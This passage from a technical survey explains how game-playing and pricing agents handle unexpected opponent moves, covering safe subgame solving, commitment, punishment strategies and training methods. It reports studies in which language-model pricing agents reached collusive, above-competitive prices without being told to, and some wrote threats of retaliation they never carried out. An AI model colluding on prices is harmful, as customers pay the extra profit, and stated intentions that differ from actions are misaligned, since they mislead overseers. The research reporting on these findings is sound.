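Poker programs have used worst-case reasoning most thoroughly. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, partly because players can bet almost any amount. Designers therefore compute a strategy, called a blueprint, for a smaller game with only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bets some other amount, the blueprint doesn't specify a response.

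The older solution, action translation, rounds the bet to a size the blueprint includes. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, the blueprint includes bets of 50 and 100, and the opponent bets 75 with a worthless hand. Against a bet of 100, the agent should call half the time, which makes such a bluff break even. If it treats 75 as 100 and calls half the time, the bluff wins 100 chips half the time and loses 75 the other half, for an average profit of 12.5. Choosing at random between the two included sizes reduces this error. After a call, though, the agent plays on as if the pot held 200 or 300 chips, when it holds 250.

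A second solution is to compute a new strategy during play for the part of the game that follows the bet. Poker researchers call this part a subgame, although it can begin at several positions instead of one. The obvious way to solve it is to assume probabilities for the opponent's cards and find the best play given those. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, call this unsafe subgame solving. They point out that the probabilities are again zero divided by zero, and so undefined, after a bet outside the blueprint. An unsafe solver therefore has to go back to the decision before the bet, add the new bet size to the options and solve from there.

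### Making the unexpected move worthless

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the danger with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the opponent sees it. The opponent can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 for heads and costs $0.50 for tails. If the opponent plays instead, the agent guesses how the coin landed. The opponent loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

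Suppose the agent's blueprint has the opponent always sell, but the opponent plays instead. An agent that assumes heads is more likely will always guess heads. An opponent that knows this can sell heads for $0.50 and play tails for $1, for an average of $0.75. If the agent assumes tails is more likely, the opponent can play heads and sell tails, for an average of $0.25.

The safe method requires instead that the opponent gain nothing by playing, whichever coin it holds. If the agent guesses heads with probability g, playing earns the opponent 1 − 2g with heads and 2g − 1 with tails. Selling would have earned 0.50 and −0.50. The two conditions are

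1 − 2g ≤ 0.50 and 2g − 1 ≤ −0.50,

and only g = 1/4 satisfies both. The opponent then averages $0 whatever it does, which is the best result the agent can guarantee. At no point did the agent need a probability for heads.

In poker, the opponent may hold more than a thousand different hands, so a solver has to find the strategy. Brown and Sandholm's procedure, called nested subgame solving, works roughly as follows:

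1. Build a model of the game after the unexpected bet, with a limited choice of later bets.
2. For every hand the opponent could hold, estimate what it could have earned by keeping to bets in the blueprint.
3. Add a choice at the start of the model. The opponent, knowing its hand, either takes that amount and leaves or continues into the subgame.
4. Deal the opponent's hands in proportion to the chances set by the cards and the agent's own play, ignoring which hands the opponent would be likely to bet.
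5. Find an equilibrium of this enlarged game, use the agent's half and discard the opponent's half.
6. Add the result to the blueprint, and repeat if the opponent makes another unexpected bet.

If the agent's new strategy let the opponent earn more with some hand than that hand's exit payment, the opponent would continue with that hand and the agent would do worse in the enlarged game. The solver therefore looks for a strategy that makes continuing no better than leaving, whatever hand the opponent holds.

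### Safe compared with what

The same construction can improve a poor reply already in the blueprint. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) states that, in this case, every equilibrium of the enlarged game gives a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint if each exit payment equals the most the opponent could earn against the blueprint. Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy does against its own.

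Brown and Sandholm's own version of Coin Toss shows how much this leaves open. In the blueprint, the opponent now plays three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails, so once the opponent has played, the probability of heads is 60%. The agent can also forfeit, which pays the opponent $1. Its blueprint strategy is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit otherwise.

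| Method | Agent's chance of guessing heads | Most the opponent can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Resolve | 50% to 75% | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 50% | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | $0 |

Resolve is the basic safe method. Against the blueprint, the opponent earns 0 by playing with heads and 0.50 by playing with tails, so these are the exit payoffs. Resolve accepts any strategy that gives the opponent no more than these amounts, including the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, for using stricter equilibrium concepts in subgame solving.

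Maxmargin pushes the opponent's earnings as far below the exit payments as it can. Brown and Sandholm introduced Reach-Maxmargin, which also accounts for what the opponent passed up earlier. An opponent that plays with heads could have sold for $0.50, so the agent can let the opponent earn up to $0.50 with heads and concentrate on tails. The method still does not reach equilibrium because the exit payment for tails comes from the blueprint's poor reply.

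The blueprint has no reply to a truly unexpected bet, so it can't be used to set the exit payments. Brown and Sandholm use estimates instead, which weakens the guarantee. For Maxmargin in games where all actions are public, they prove that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level achievable by changing play in those subgames. They also give a reason to expect small errors. In one poker game, a model 0.02% of the full size produced a strategy for one player that lost up to 112 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. But the value of perfect play estimated from the same model was 35 thousandths, close to the true 37.

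Errors in the estimates can still make strict constraints unwise. Suppose two of the opponent's hands have estimated exit payments of 1 and 10. One strategy for the agent limits the first hand to 0.99 and the second to 9.99, while another limits them to 1.01 and 0. Resolve and Maxmargin both choose the first strategy, because the other lets the first hand earn 0.01 more than its exit payment. If the estimates could be wrong by much more than 0.01, the other strategy is clearly better. Brown and Sandholm therefore developed a version that treats the exit payments as uncertain.

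### How much safety was worth

Brown and Sandholm tested responses to unexpected bets in a shortened form of hold'em. One player could bet 50%, 75% or 100% of the pot, but the second player's model left out the 75% bet. They calculated the second player's exploitability under several ways of responding to that bet, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability |
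|---|---|
| Random rounding to a known bet | 1,465 |
| Resolve | 150.2 |
| Unsafe solving | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 119.1 |

Rounding did very poorly. For comparison, a player who folds every hand of ordinary two-player hold'em loses 750. Unsafe solving did about as well as Resolve, so most of the improvement came from computing a reply to the actual bet, and the safety constraint added little. When Reach-Maxmargin started from the same earlier decision as unsafe solving, it did no better, scoring 149.2.

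Safety mattered more in another experiment, where the blueprint saved space by treating groups of similar hands alike. In the larger of two versions of the shortened game, a blueprint with 200 groups had an exploitability of 283.7. Unsafe solving cut this to 65.6, and Resolve only to 179.6. A blueprint with 30,000 groups had an exploitability of 41.4, which Resolve lowered to 23.1 but unsafe solving raised to 396.8. An agent that assumes beliefs may therefore do better most of the time but occasionally make a decent strategy nearly ten times as exploitable, and a designer who can't measure exploitability wouldn't know which had happened.

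Brown and Sandholm's full poker program, Libratus, used nested solving from the third of the four betting rounds onwards. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The professionals could bet any amount, so unusual sizes were an obvious way to look for weaknesses.

### Looking only part of the way ahead

Libratus had to solve each subgame to the end of the hand, which was too slow in the early rounds. Stopping sooner requires estimating what each position is worth, which is harder than in chess because of hidden information.

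*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If the agent looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will reply with these probabilities, all three of its moves have an expected value of 0. It might then choose rock every time, and an opponent that noticed would always choose paper.

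Their solution lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at each point where the search stops. The opponent must make the same choice at all positions it can't tell apart. The agent needs a plan that holds up against each strategy on the list. When Brown and colleagues tested this on the missing 75% bet, the agent was more exploitable with one strategy on the list than with rounding. With 16 strategies, it was nearly as hard to exploit as if the blueprint had included the bet. Even a short list covers many possibilities because the opponent chooses separately at each stopping point. Ten strategies at 100 points give 10 to the power 100 combinations.

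A different team developed DeepStack at about the same time as Libratus, using a different method. They trained a function that estimates the value of every hand from both players' beliefs about each other's cards, which let DeepStack re-solve the game after each bet without searching to the end. Brown and colleagues, a rival team, report that DeepStack needed over a million core hours of computation, against 700 for the strategy of their own program, Modicum. They also say that DeepStack beat professionals who weren't specialists in this form of poker but was never shown to beat earlier top programs. They add that either method could suit some games better than the other.

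### Games with more to hide

Safe solving gets harder as players know less, because the solver must consider every situation consistent with the players' shared knowledge. In two-player hold'em, that means at most about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In fog-of-war chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, the number of situations can reach 10^18.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for this game. Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits its observations, usually no more than a million, and samples up to a few hundred of them at random before each move. It then builds a subgame, using a modified form of Resolve, and searches for an equilibrium. The list depends only on the rules and the observations, so a foolish or bizarre move by the opponent can't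 empty it, whereas such a move could empty SPARTA's list of hands in Hanabi.

To keep the subgame small, Obscuro drops a position once it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. Zhang and Sandholm concede that dropped positions can affect the right decision, so the method isn't always sound in theory. In practice, Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player. It also randomizes less than its computed equilibrium strategy would. It chooses among at most three moves, and randomizes only when it estimates that doing so is safe. With this restriction it scored 70.2% against a version that randomized freely, so following an approximate equilibrium exactly wasn't the best policy.

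Stratego is a board game where players hide the identities of their pieces, and there are more than 10 to the power 33 possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego without solving subgames. Like learned belief search in Hanabi, it guesses the hidden information with a network trained on self-play games and simulates each candidate move. But it then shifts its policy towards the moves that did well, instead of picking the move with the best average result. A penalty for departing from the trained policy limits the shift, which should also limit the damage from a wrong guess.

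Ataraxos therefore relies on beliefs that assume its opponent plays as it does. During training, its designers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the belief network, to help it generalize to positions that other kinds of players reach. In earlier work on the same type of search, Sokota and colleagues found that several variants of the underlying update converged towards a noisy equilibrium. They took this as a sign, though not a proof, that such search may be safe in zero-sum games.

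The program won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program wouldn't adapt to him. The result is good evidence that an agent can resist a skilled human without a worst-case guarantee, but weaker evidence that it can resist opponents trained specifically to beat it, such as the ones that defeated a superhuman Go program.

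### Where the guarantee stops

Safe subgame solving limits the opponent's gain, which protects the agent only if the opponent's gain is the agent's loss. In the entry example, which isn't zero-sum, always answering r makes entry worthless to the opponent but earns the agent 0 if the opponent has entered through L. Limiting the opponent's gain is a reasonable way to discourage entry, but it doesn't protect the agent once entry has occurred. For that, the agent has to apply worst-case reasoning to its own payoffs, as in the calculation that gave 2/3.

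A third player causes a similar problem. One opponent's mistake can shift the agent's winnings to the other opponent, so even an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the agent a minimum result. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) addresses how to extend these methods to such games.

The agent's model also has to include the worst case. If the opponent could enter in a third way that gave the agent −5 after either reply, the agent would no longer be guaranteed 2/3. Poker avoids this problem because the rules list every legal bet, including those the blueprint leaves out.

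Even in two-player zero-sum games, a cautious strategy can earn much less against weak opponents than the best response would. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy averages 0 against someone who always chooses rock, while always choosing paper would win a point every round. In the entry example, if we knew from records that 90% of entrants play R, answering r would earn 1.8 on average, nearly three times the guaranteed 2/3.

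Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm answer this objection with safe exploitation. An agent can depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent if it risks no more than the opponent's earlier mistakes have already given it. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the opponent has a fourth move, which always loses a point. Once the opponent has made that move, the agent can play paper with certainty in the next round. At worst it loses the point it gained and breaks even overall. The agent must count what it gains from the opponent's mistakes on average, because its actual winnings may also come from lucky cards.

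This recovers only part of what a cautious agent gives up. If an opponent always chooses rock and never uses the fourth move, the agent gains no winnings to risk, because rock does as well as any other sensible move against an equilibrium strategy. The agent must then keep randomizing, even after a thousand rocks in a row. A first surprise also usually comes before the agent has built up any winnings, unless the surprising move is itself a mistake that reduces the opponent's expected payoff. In Coin Toss, an opponent that plays with heads when it could have sold for $0.50 has made such a mistake against the blueprint, and Reach-Maxmargin lets the agent use that gift in its next guess.

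## Fifth view: carry out the response fixed in advance

The way an agent answers entries affects whether opponents enter at all. An agent that takes the entry as given and looks for the best answer ignores this effect. In the entry example, an agent known to answer r keeps the opponent out and earns 2, while one known to answer l earns only 1. The agent or its designer can therefore choose the reply before play starts, judge it mainly by its effect on the opponent's first move, and carry it out if the opponent enters anyway.

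### When planning ahead and reconsidering disagree

An agent can choose its whole policy before play, or it can work out the best action at each information set when it gets there. Both methods give the same reply if the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy. For example, with fixed entry probabilities, the best plan and the best reply after an entry are both l if p is above 2/3 and both r if p is below 2/3.

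The methods can disagree when the opponent's behaviour does depend on the policy. If the agent answers l with probability q, an opponent that knows q stays out when q is below 2/3 and plays L when q is above 2/3. The agent earns 2 in the first case and only q in the second, so before play it should keep q below 2/3. Once an opponent has entered, changing q can no longer affect that move, and an agent that reconsiders will answer l whenever p is above 2/3.

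A disagreement can therefore arise only if the opponent's earlier choice depends on the reply it expects, and the reply that leads to the best earlier choice is worse than another reply under the agent's current belief. An agent that treats entries as equal trembles would answer r even without a commitment, but one that uses forward induction loses one unit by answering r. For any p above 2/3, the loss is 3p − 2.

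A commitment can't deter opponents that don't know about it. Suppose a fraction f of opponents are outsiders that always play L, and the rest know the agent's policy. Always answering r earns 2(1 − f) on average and always answering l earns 1, so r is better when f is below 50%. A partial commitment does better than either. With q = 0.65, informed opponents still stay out and the agent earns 0.65 against outsiders, so the policy beats always answering l when f is below 74%. But the informed opponents have to know the probability, and they can't learn it from a few observed replies.

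### A trigger and a punishment

In a longer interaction, the agent needs a way to recognize a deviation and a plan for the rounds that follow. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, sketches a framework with three parts:

- A cooperative policy for each agent. Together, these policies maximize a welfare function, a formula that combines both agents' expected payoffs and that the two sides agree on in advance.
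- A switching rule, which takes everything the agent has observed and returns either Stay or Switch.
- A punishment policy, which the agent follows after the rule returns Switch.

Clifton gives three examples of switching rules from research on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error.

| The agent switches when | Source |
|---|---|
| The other agent's action differs from what its cooperative policy would do | Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017 |
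| The agent's average reward falls short of the value of cooperation by more than a set margin | Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017 |
| A trained model gives too low a probability that the other agent is cooperating | Wang and colleagues, 2018 |

The first rule works only if the agent can see the other's actions and knows what cooperation required. The second needs only the agent's own rewards, but the agent can mistake bad luck for defection and miss deviations that reduce its rewards by less than the margin. The third can handle incomplete observations, but depends on whether the model was trained on the kind of defection the agent encounters. An agent could also use one of the statistical tests for a changed opponent as its switching rule. A false alarm would then start a punishment, which is worse than a mistaken change of belief because the other agent may retaliate.

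The harshest punishment policy holds the other agent to the lowest payoff the punisher can force on it. Clifton describes this as a generalization of grim trigger, a repeated-game strategy that punishes the first deviation forever. If both agents use this policy and can see each other's actions, neither gains by deviating. But Clifton considers it a very dangerous way to promote cooperation.

### What one mistake costs

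*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Under grim trigger, a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat deters any player who values the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

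Suppose each player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. Cooperation survives one round with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and n rounds with probability 0.9801ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 34 rounds and to 13% after 100. Once cooperation ends, both players earn about 1 per round instead of 3, although neither meant to end it.

Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, limits the punishment to one round. But if both players use it, a single mistake leads them to take turns defecting. Each then averages 2 per round until another mistake changes the pattern. If mistakes are rare, the long-run average is also 2.

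A generous player answers a defection with cooperation with probability g. An opponent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 from the defection and loses 3 if the player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. A patient opponent is therefore better off cooperating as long as g is below 2/3. If both players set g to 1/2, each mistake leads to one retaliation on average, counting retaliations against retaliations. With mistakes in 1% of each player's moves, they would average about 2.96 per round. The partial commitment in the entry example is generous in the same way.

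A contrite player uses tit for tat but accepts punishment for its own mistakes. If it defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round while the other player retaliates, and both cooperate after that. Contrition works when a player knows it has made a mistake, which a program can detect by comparing its intended action with the one it carried out. It fails when a player misreads the other's cooperation as defection, because the other sees the player's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. Generosity can end the cycle of retaliation in both cases, but it also lets some deliberate defections go unpunished.

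Some trained programs have learned a forgiving rule without being programmed with it. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that its most successful pricing programs learned win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If both players follow it in the prisoner's dilemma, an accidental defection leads both to defect for one round and then cooperate again. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) studies a pricing program that follows much the same rule. It charges the competitive price after a rival deviates and returns to the monopoly price once both firms have charged the competitive price for a round.

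### Forcing a pricing algorithm to cut its price

Pricing programs offer the most direct evidence of how learned agents respond to deviations, because a researcher can make one program deviate and watch the other. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated a market with two sellers of similar products in 2020. Each seller used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every action in every situation. The programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so each table covered 225 situations. The programs tried random prices often at first, then less and less.

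Training ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. In the main set of 1,000 runs, the sellers earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. Customers pay for this extra profit, so economists and regulators want to know what sustains it.

Calvano and his co-authors then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other seller followed its learned policy throughout, and the first seller returned to its own in the next period. The other seller responded by cutting its price, and both prices then rose gradually back. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the forced cut. This punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases,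 the forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit, typically by 3% to 4%.

None of the programs learned grim trigger. Calvano and his co-authors explain that random experiments would soon have set it off and trapped both sellers in a price war, so only strategies that could restart cooperation lasted through training.

### Punishment, or a return to habit

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that forced price increases also set off price wars. A seller that raises its price isn't taking customers from its rivals, so a price war looks odd as a punishment for cheating. They also found that programs could settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish departures from them. They accept that an equilibrium can include such behaviour. Grim trigger can punish any departure from the plan, including a generous one.

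The most thorough challenge is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market and then switched learning off. The original pattern appeared again. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. But in 960 pairs, the rival also lowered its price when the other seller was forced to raise its price.

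They explain the return by following the two fixed policies from each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Such a pair goes back to its usual prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that the rival recognized a deviation. Calvano and his co-authors had found the same property in 92% of their runs and interpreted it as a robust ability to restart cooperation. They also argued that a mechanical return wouldn't explain why both sellers sometimes cut below the forced price. That argument seems weak, since a table can assign any price to a rarely visited situation. Pairs with random tables returned in only 70% of trials and took nearly three times as long, so training does matter.

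Deterrence depends more on whether a deviation is profitable than on whether the response counts as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that the one-period price cut loses money in 92% of pairs. They then calculate the best long-run plan against each seller's fixed policy and find that it would raise profits by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in five pairs trained with the original stopping rule. Most of the policies therefore deter a rival that cheats once and returns to its old behaviour, but few would deter one that could study them and plan ahead.

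The learned responses also worked poorly with new partners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different runs, with learning still off, the average fell to 0.13. In another test, each seller faced a grim-trigger opponent that started at a cooperative price, and 77% undercut it within four periods. The sellers had never met this strategy in training and could no longer learn that it would punish undercutting.

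Newer learning methods give mixed results. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained sellers with soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks and can choose any price in a range. After 50,000 periods, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested, and when it was profitable, the gain was usually tiny. This percentage doesn't by itself show how often the sellers learned to punish cuts, because it was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and a seller had little to gain from a cut.

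### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the agents used GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 periods and were told to maximize long-run profit. Fish and colleagues identified worry about price wars as one cause of the high prices, based partly on a statistical link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price.

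Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show that such a link can mislead. They found the link in an agent that had been set to value only the current period, and so had nothing to gain from punishing anyone. Their test copies a running market, forces one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compares the rival's next price in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers as far as possible, so any difference in the rival's price should come from the cut.

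Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched the full amount of a 10% cut, while a seller maximizing its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other agents wrote about price wars or retaliation in their notes but never retaliated, so an agent's stated threats are poor evidence of what it will do. Directly instructing an agent to punish cuts worked better. When Tran and Yu told a smaller model to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the competitive price, it did so, and cutting became unprofitable.

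They also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | Price when paired with a copy | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | About competitive | Almost none |
| A tit-for-tat player | Just above monopoly | None |
| A frequent cheater | Just above monopoly | Usually matches it in full |

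The second and third agents earned nearly the same profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level. The second had learned that cutting its price led to retaliation, but it had never needed to retaliate. The third had learned to match cuts because doing so was profitable against the cheater, and as a side effect this made cheating unprofitable for its copies. Even this deterrent was fragile, since a 10% cut reliably lost money in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

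The cheater would have stopped for ten periods if the agent had answered with a costly price war. No language model discovered this by itself, because in each of nine runs the agent tried such a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn from it. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training, the agent learned to wage one. But in three of four runs, its copies waged price wars only in situations like those they had trained in. A designer who wants a fixed punishment therefore has to train the agent to use it in the situations where it may be needed, even if successful deterrence would make them rare.

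### A threat that has already failed

Suppose an opponent enters through L despite the agent's commitment. Answering r now earns 0 instead of 1 and can't undo the entry. If the agent believes p = 1, r also violates sequential rationality, which requires the best reply under current beliefs. But an opponent that expects the agent to reconsider then will not take the threat seriously.

Conitzer and Oesterheld note that tit for tat has this weakness too. After a single defection, retaliating starts a feud that averages 2 per round, while forgiving restores the 3 per round from cooperation. Any player patient enough to be deterred by tit for tat is also patient enough to prefer forgiving. Grim trigger avoids the problem because defecting is the best reply to a player who will defect forever. Win-stay, lose-shift also avoids it if players value the next round at least half as much as the current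 one. Where such a punishment is available, the agent doesn't need a commitment. The single-round entry game has no such punishment when p is above 2/3.

In repeated play, the agent may recover the loss. It loses one unit by replying r to an entry through L, but it gets one unit more from each later opponent that hears of this and stays out than from an entrant it answers with l. Carrying out the threat is then an ordinary investment in reputation. This argument fails against a last opponent, or one whose experience nobody else will learn about.

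### Letting the opponent check

A verifiable commitment is another answer to the objection. If the opponent can confirm before it moves that the agent will respond to entry with r, and it understands its own payoffs, it stays out and the agent never suffers the loss from carrying out r. An opponent with a copy of the agent's program can check this by running the program on an input in which the opponent enters, which it can't do with a person.

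Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss games in which each side submits a program that can read the other's code. In the simplest solution to a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each program cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. Neither side can gain by submitting anything else, but a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. A more robust program cooperates with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The 1% ensures that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options in a way the other can verify. The agent in the entry example could apply this by deleting l from its program.

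A network with fixed weights is already committed in a sense, since its policy doesn't change during play. An agent that searches for a better move at each turn can change its policy, and an informed opponent can anticipate the result. Safe subgame solving in poker is one way to combine commitment with search. It recomputes the reply but doesn't let the opponent earn more than it could have earned by avoiding the unexpected move. In the entry example, that limit would let a surprised agent raise q to at most 2/3.

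Checking a language-model agent is harder. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected prices, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple instruction to avoid collusion made collusion weaker. An opponent that has read the agent's instructions would still have to test how the model responds to them, and anyone able to edit the instructions could cancel the commitment.

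Verification can also encourage more commitments than are good for either side. Clifton warns of commitment races, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants to be the first to throw away the steering wheel where the other can see it. Clifton points out that transparency helps each side notice a commitment before making its own, but also makes committing more attractive, because a commitment can only deter the other side if they see it.

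The entry example contains the same race. If the agent visibly commits to r first, both earn 2. If the opponent visibly commits to L first, the agent's best reply is l, which earns the opponent 3 and the agent 1. If each commits before seeing what the other has done, the opponent plays L, the agent plays r, and both earn 0.

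## Sixth view: train so that fewer observations are unexpected

A designer can also act before any surprise happens, by exposing the agent to more kinds of behaviour in training. A wrong reply in training wastes only computing time, and the agent can return to the same situation thousands of times to learn what reward each reply brings, whereas a deployed agent may get one attempt. The range of situations met in training can matter a great deal. In most runs, Tran and Yu's pricing agents waged price wars only in situations like those they had trained in.

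In the entry example, the designer could force the opponent to enter in some training games. The agent would then base its reply on evidence. But whether it learned l or r would depend on the designer's mix of L and R, so the hard part is choosing which opponents to train against.

### Populations, best responses and attackers

The simplest method is to train the agent with a population of partners. The designer trains several partners separately, with different random seeds or rewards, and freezes them. In each training game, the agent plays with a partner drawn at random and isn't told which one. An agent with memory can learn to recognize the partner from its moves and adapt.

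*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports some evidence for this from Hanabi. Belief networks trained on games from several policies predicted hidden cards in a new policy's games almost as accurately as a network trained on that policy. But a population helps only if some of its members do things the agent would not otherwise see. A hundred opponents trained separately against agents that answer r would probably all stay out, and the agent would learn nothing about entry.

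Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, build the population systematically:

1. Start with one or more policies for each player.
2. Play every policy of one player against every policy of the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a small game, usually for an equilibrium. This gives each player a mixture of its current policies.
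4. For each player, train a new policy that does as well as possible against the other's mixture, and add it to the table.
5. Repeat until the new policies no longer improve on the mixtures.

In the entry example, suppose PSRO starts with an opponent that stays out and an agent that answers r. Neither can improve on its payoff of 2, so the procedure stops at once, and the agent never trains against an entrant. If the agent starts with l instead, PSRO adds an opponent that plays L, then stops at (L, l).

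Adversarial training searches more directly for situations the agent handles badly. The designer freezes the agent, trains an attacker against it, then trains the agent against the attacker, and repeats. In zero-sum games, an attacker that raises its own payoff also lowers the agent's. In other games, the designer has to decide which of the two to reward. In the entry example, an attacker rewarded for lowering the agent's payoff plays L against r and R against l. If the agent trains against all past attackers, its average use of l approaches 2/3, the worst-case reply from the fourth view.

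### Conventions that only copies share

In cooperative games, surprises often come from partners who have learned different conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-move game. A pet is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and only Alice can see which. She can turn a light on, leave it off, give up 5 in reward to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob then guesses the pet or takes 0.5. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

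Agents trained by self-play learn a code, such as "on means dog", and score 10 with their own partners. But the agents in half of the training runs learn the opposite code. When Hu and colleagues paired Alices and Bobs from ten separate runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

Other-play, a 2020 method by several of the same researchers, removes such codes. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel things without changing the game. The program randomly relabels one partner's view in each training game, and the agents maximize their average score over all relabellings. In the pet game, randomly swapping "cat" and "dog" for Bob makes the light code fail half the time, so it averages 0. Removing the barrier still earns 10 − 5 = 5, because Bob guesses whatever he sees.

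Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it prevents only the conventions that break them. In Hanabi, it stops agents from giving red and blue hints different arbitrary meanings. But agents can still agree to use hints about a card's number instead of its colour to mean "play this", because numbers and colours have different roles in the rules.

### Reading past moves as random

Off-belief learning uses different policies to interpret the past and to predict the future. The designer fixes a base policy, π₀, for interpreting moves that players have already made. The new policy, π₁, is the one the agent learns, and the agent assumes that everyone will follow it from now on. At an information set I, the value of an action x is

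Q(x) = the sum, over the positions h in I, of P₀(h given I) × u₁(h, x).

Here P₀(h given I) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives if everyone has followed π₀ so far. The payoff u₁(h, x) is what the team can expect if everyone follows π₁ after x. The new policy chooses each action x with probability proportional to exp(Q(x) / T), where the temperature T controls how often it makes mistakes.

If π₀ gives every action a positive probability, every observation the rules allow has positive probability under it, so the division by zero never arises. The policy is also unique. At the last move, the values depend only on π₀ and the payoffs, so π₁ is determined there. That determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. In principle, two designers who choose the same π₀ and T therefore get the same agent, whatever random seeds they use. The proof covers games where players move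 one at a time. For simultaneous moves, the designer has to impose an order, which can affect the result.

In the pet game, let π₀ choose every action with equal probability. The calculation starts with Bob:

- If the light is on, Bob believes a cat and a dog are equally likely, because a random Alice turns it on equally often for both. A guess earns 0 on average, so he takes 0.5. The same is true if the light is off.
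- If Alice has removed the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, which earns 10.

Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. If she were instead trained to do well against a random Bob, she would do best to end the game for 1, because that Bob would often fail to use what he saw.

The method was designed for teams, but the same calculation works in the entry example. A random opponent plays L and R equally often, so p = 1/2 and the agent answers r. Equal trembles led to the same belief. This method gives that belief no better support, but at least the designer chose it openly.

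### What an agent loses without conventions

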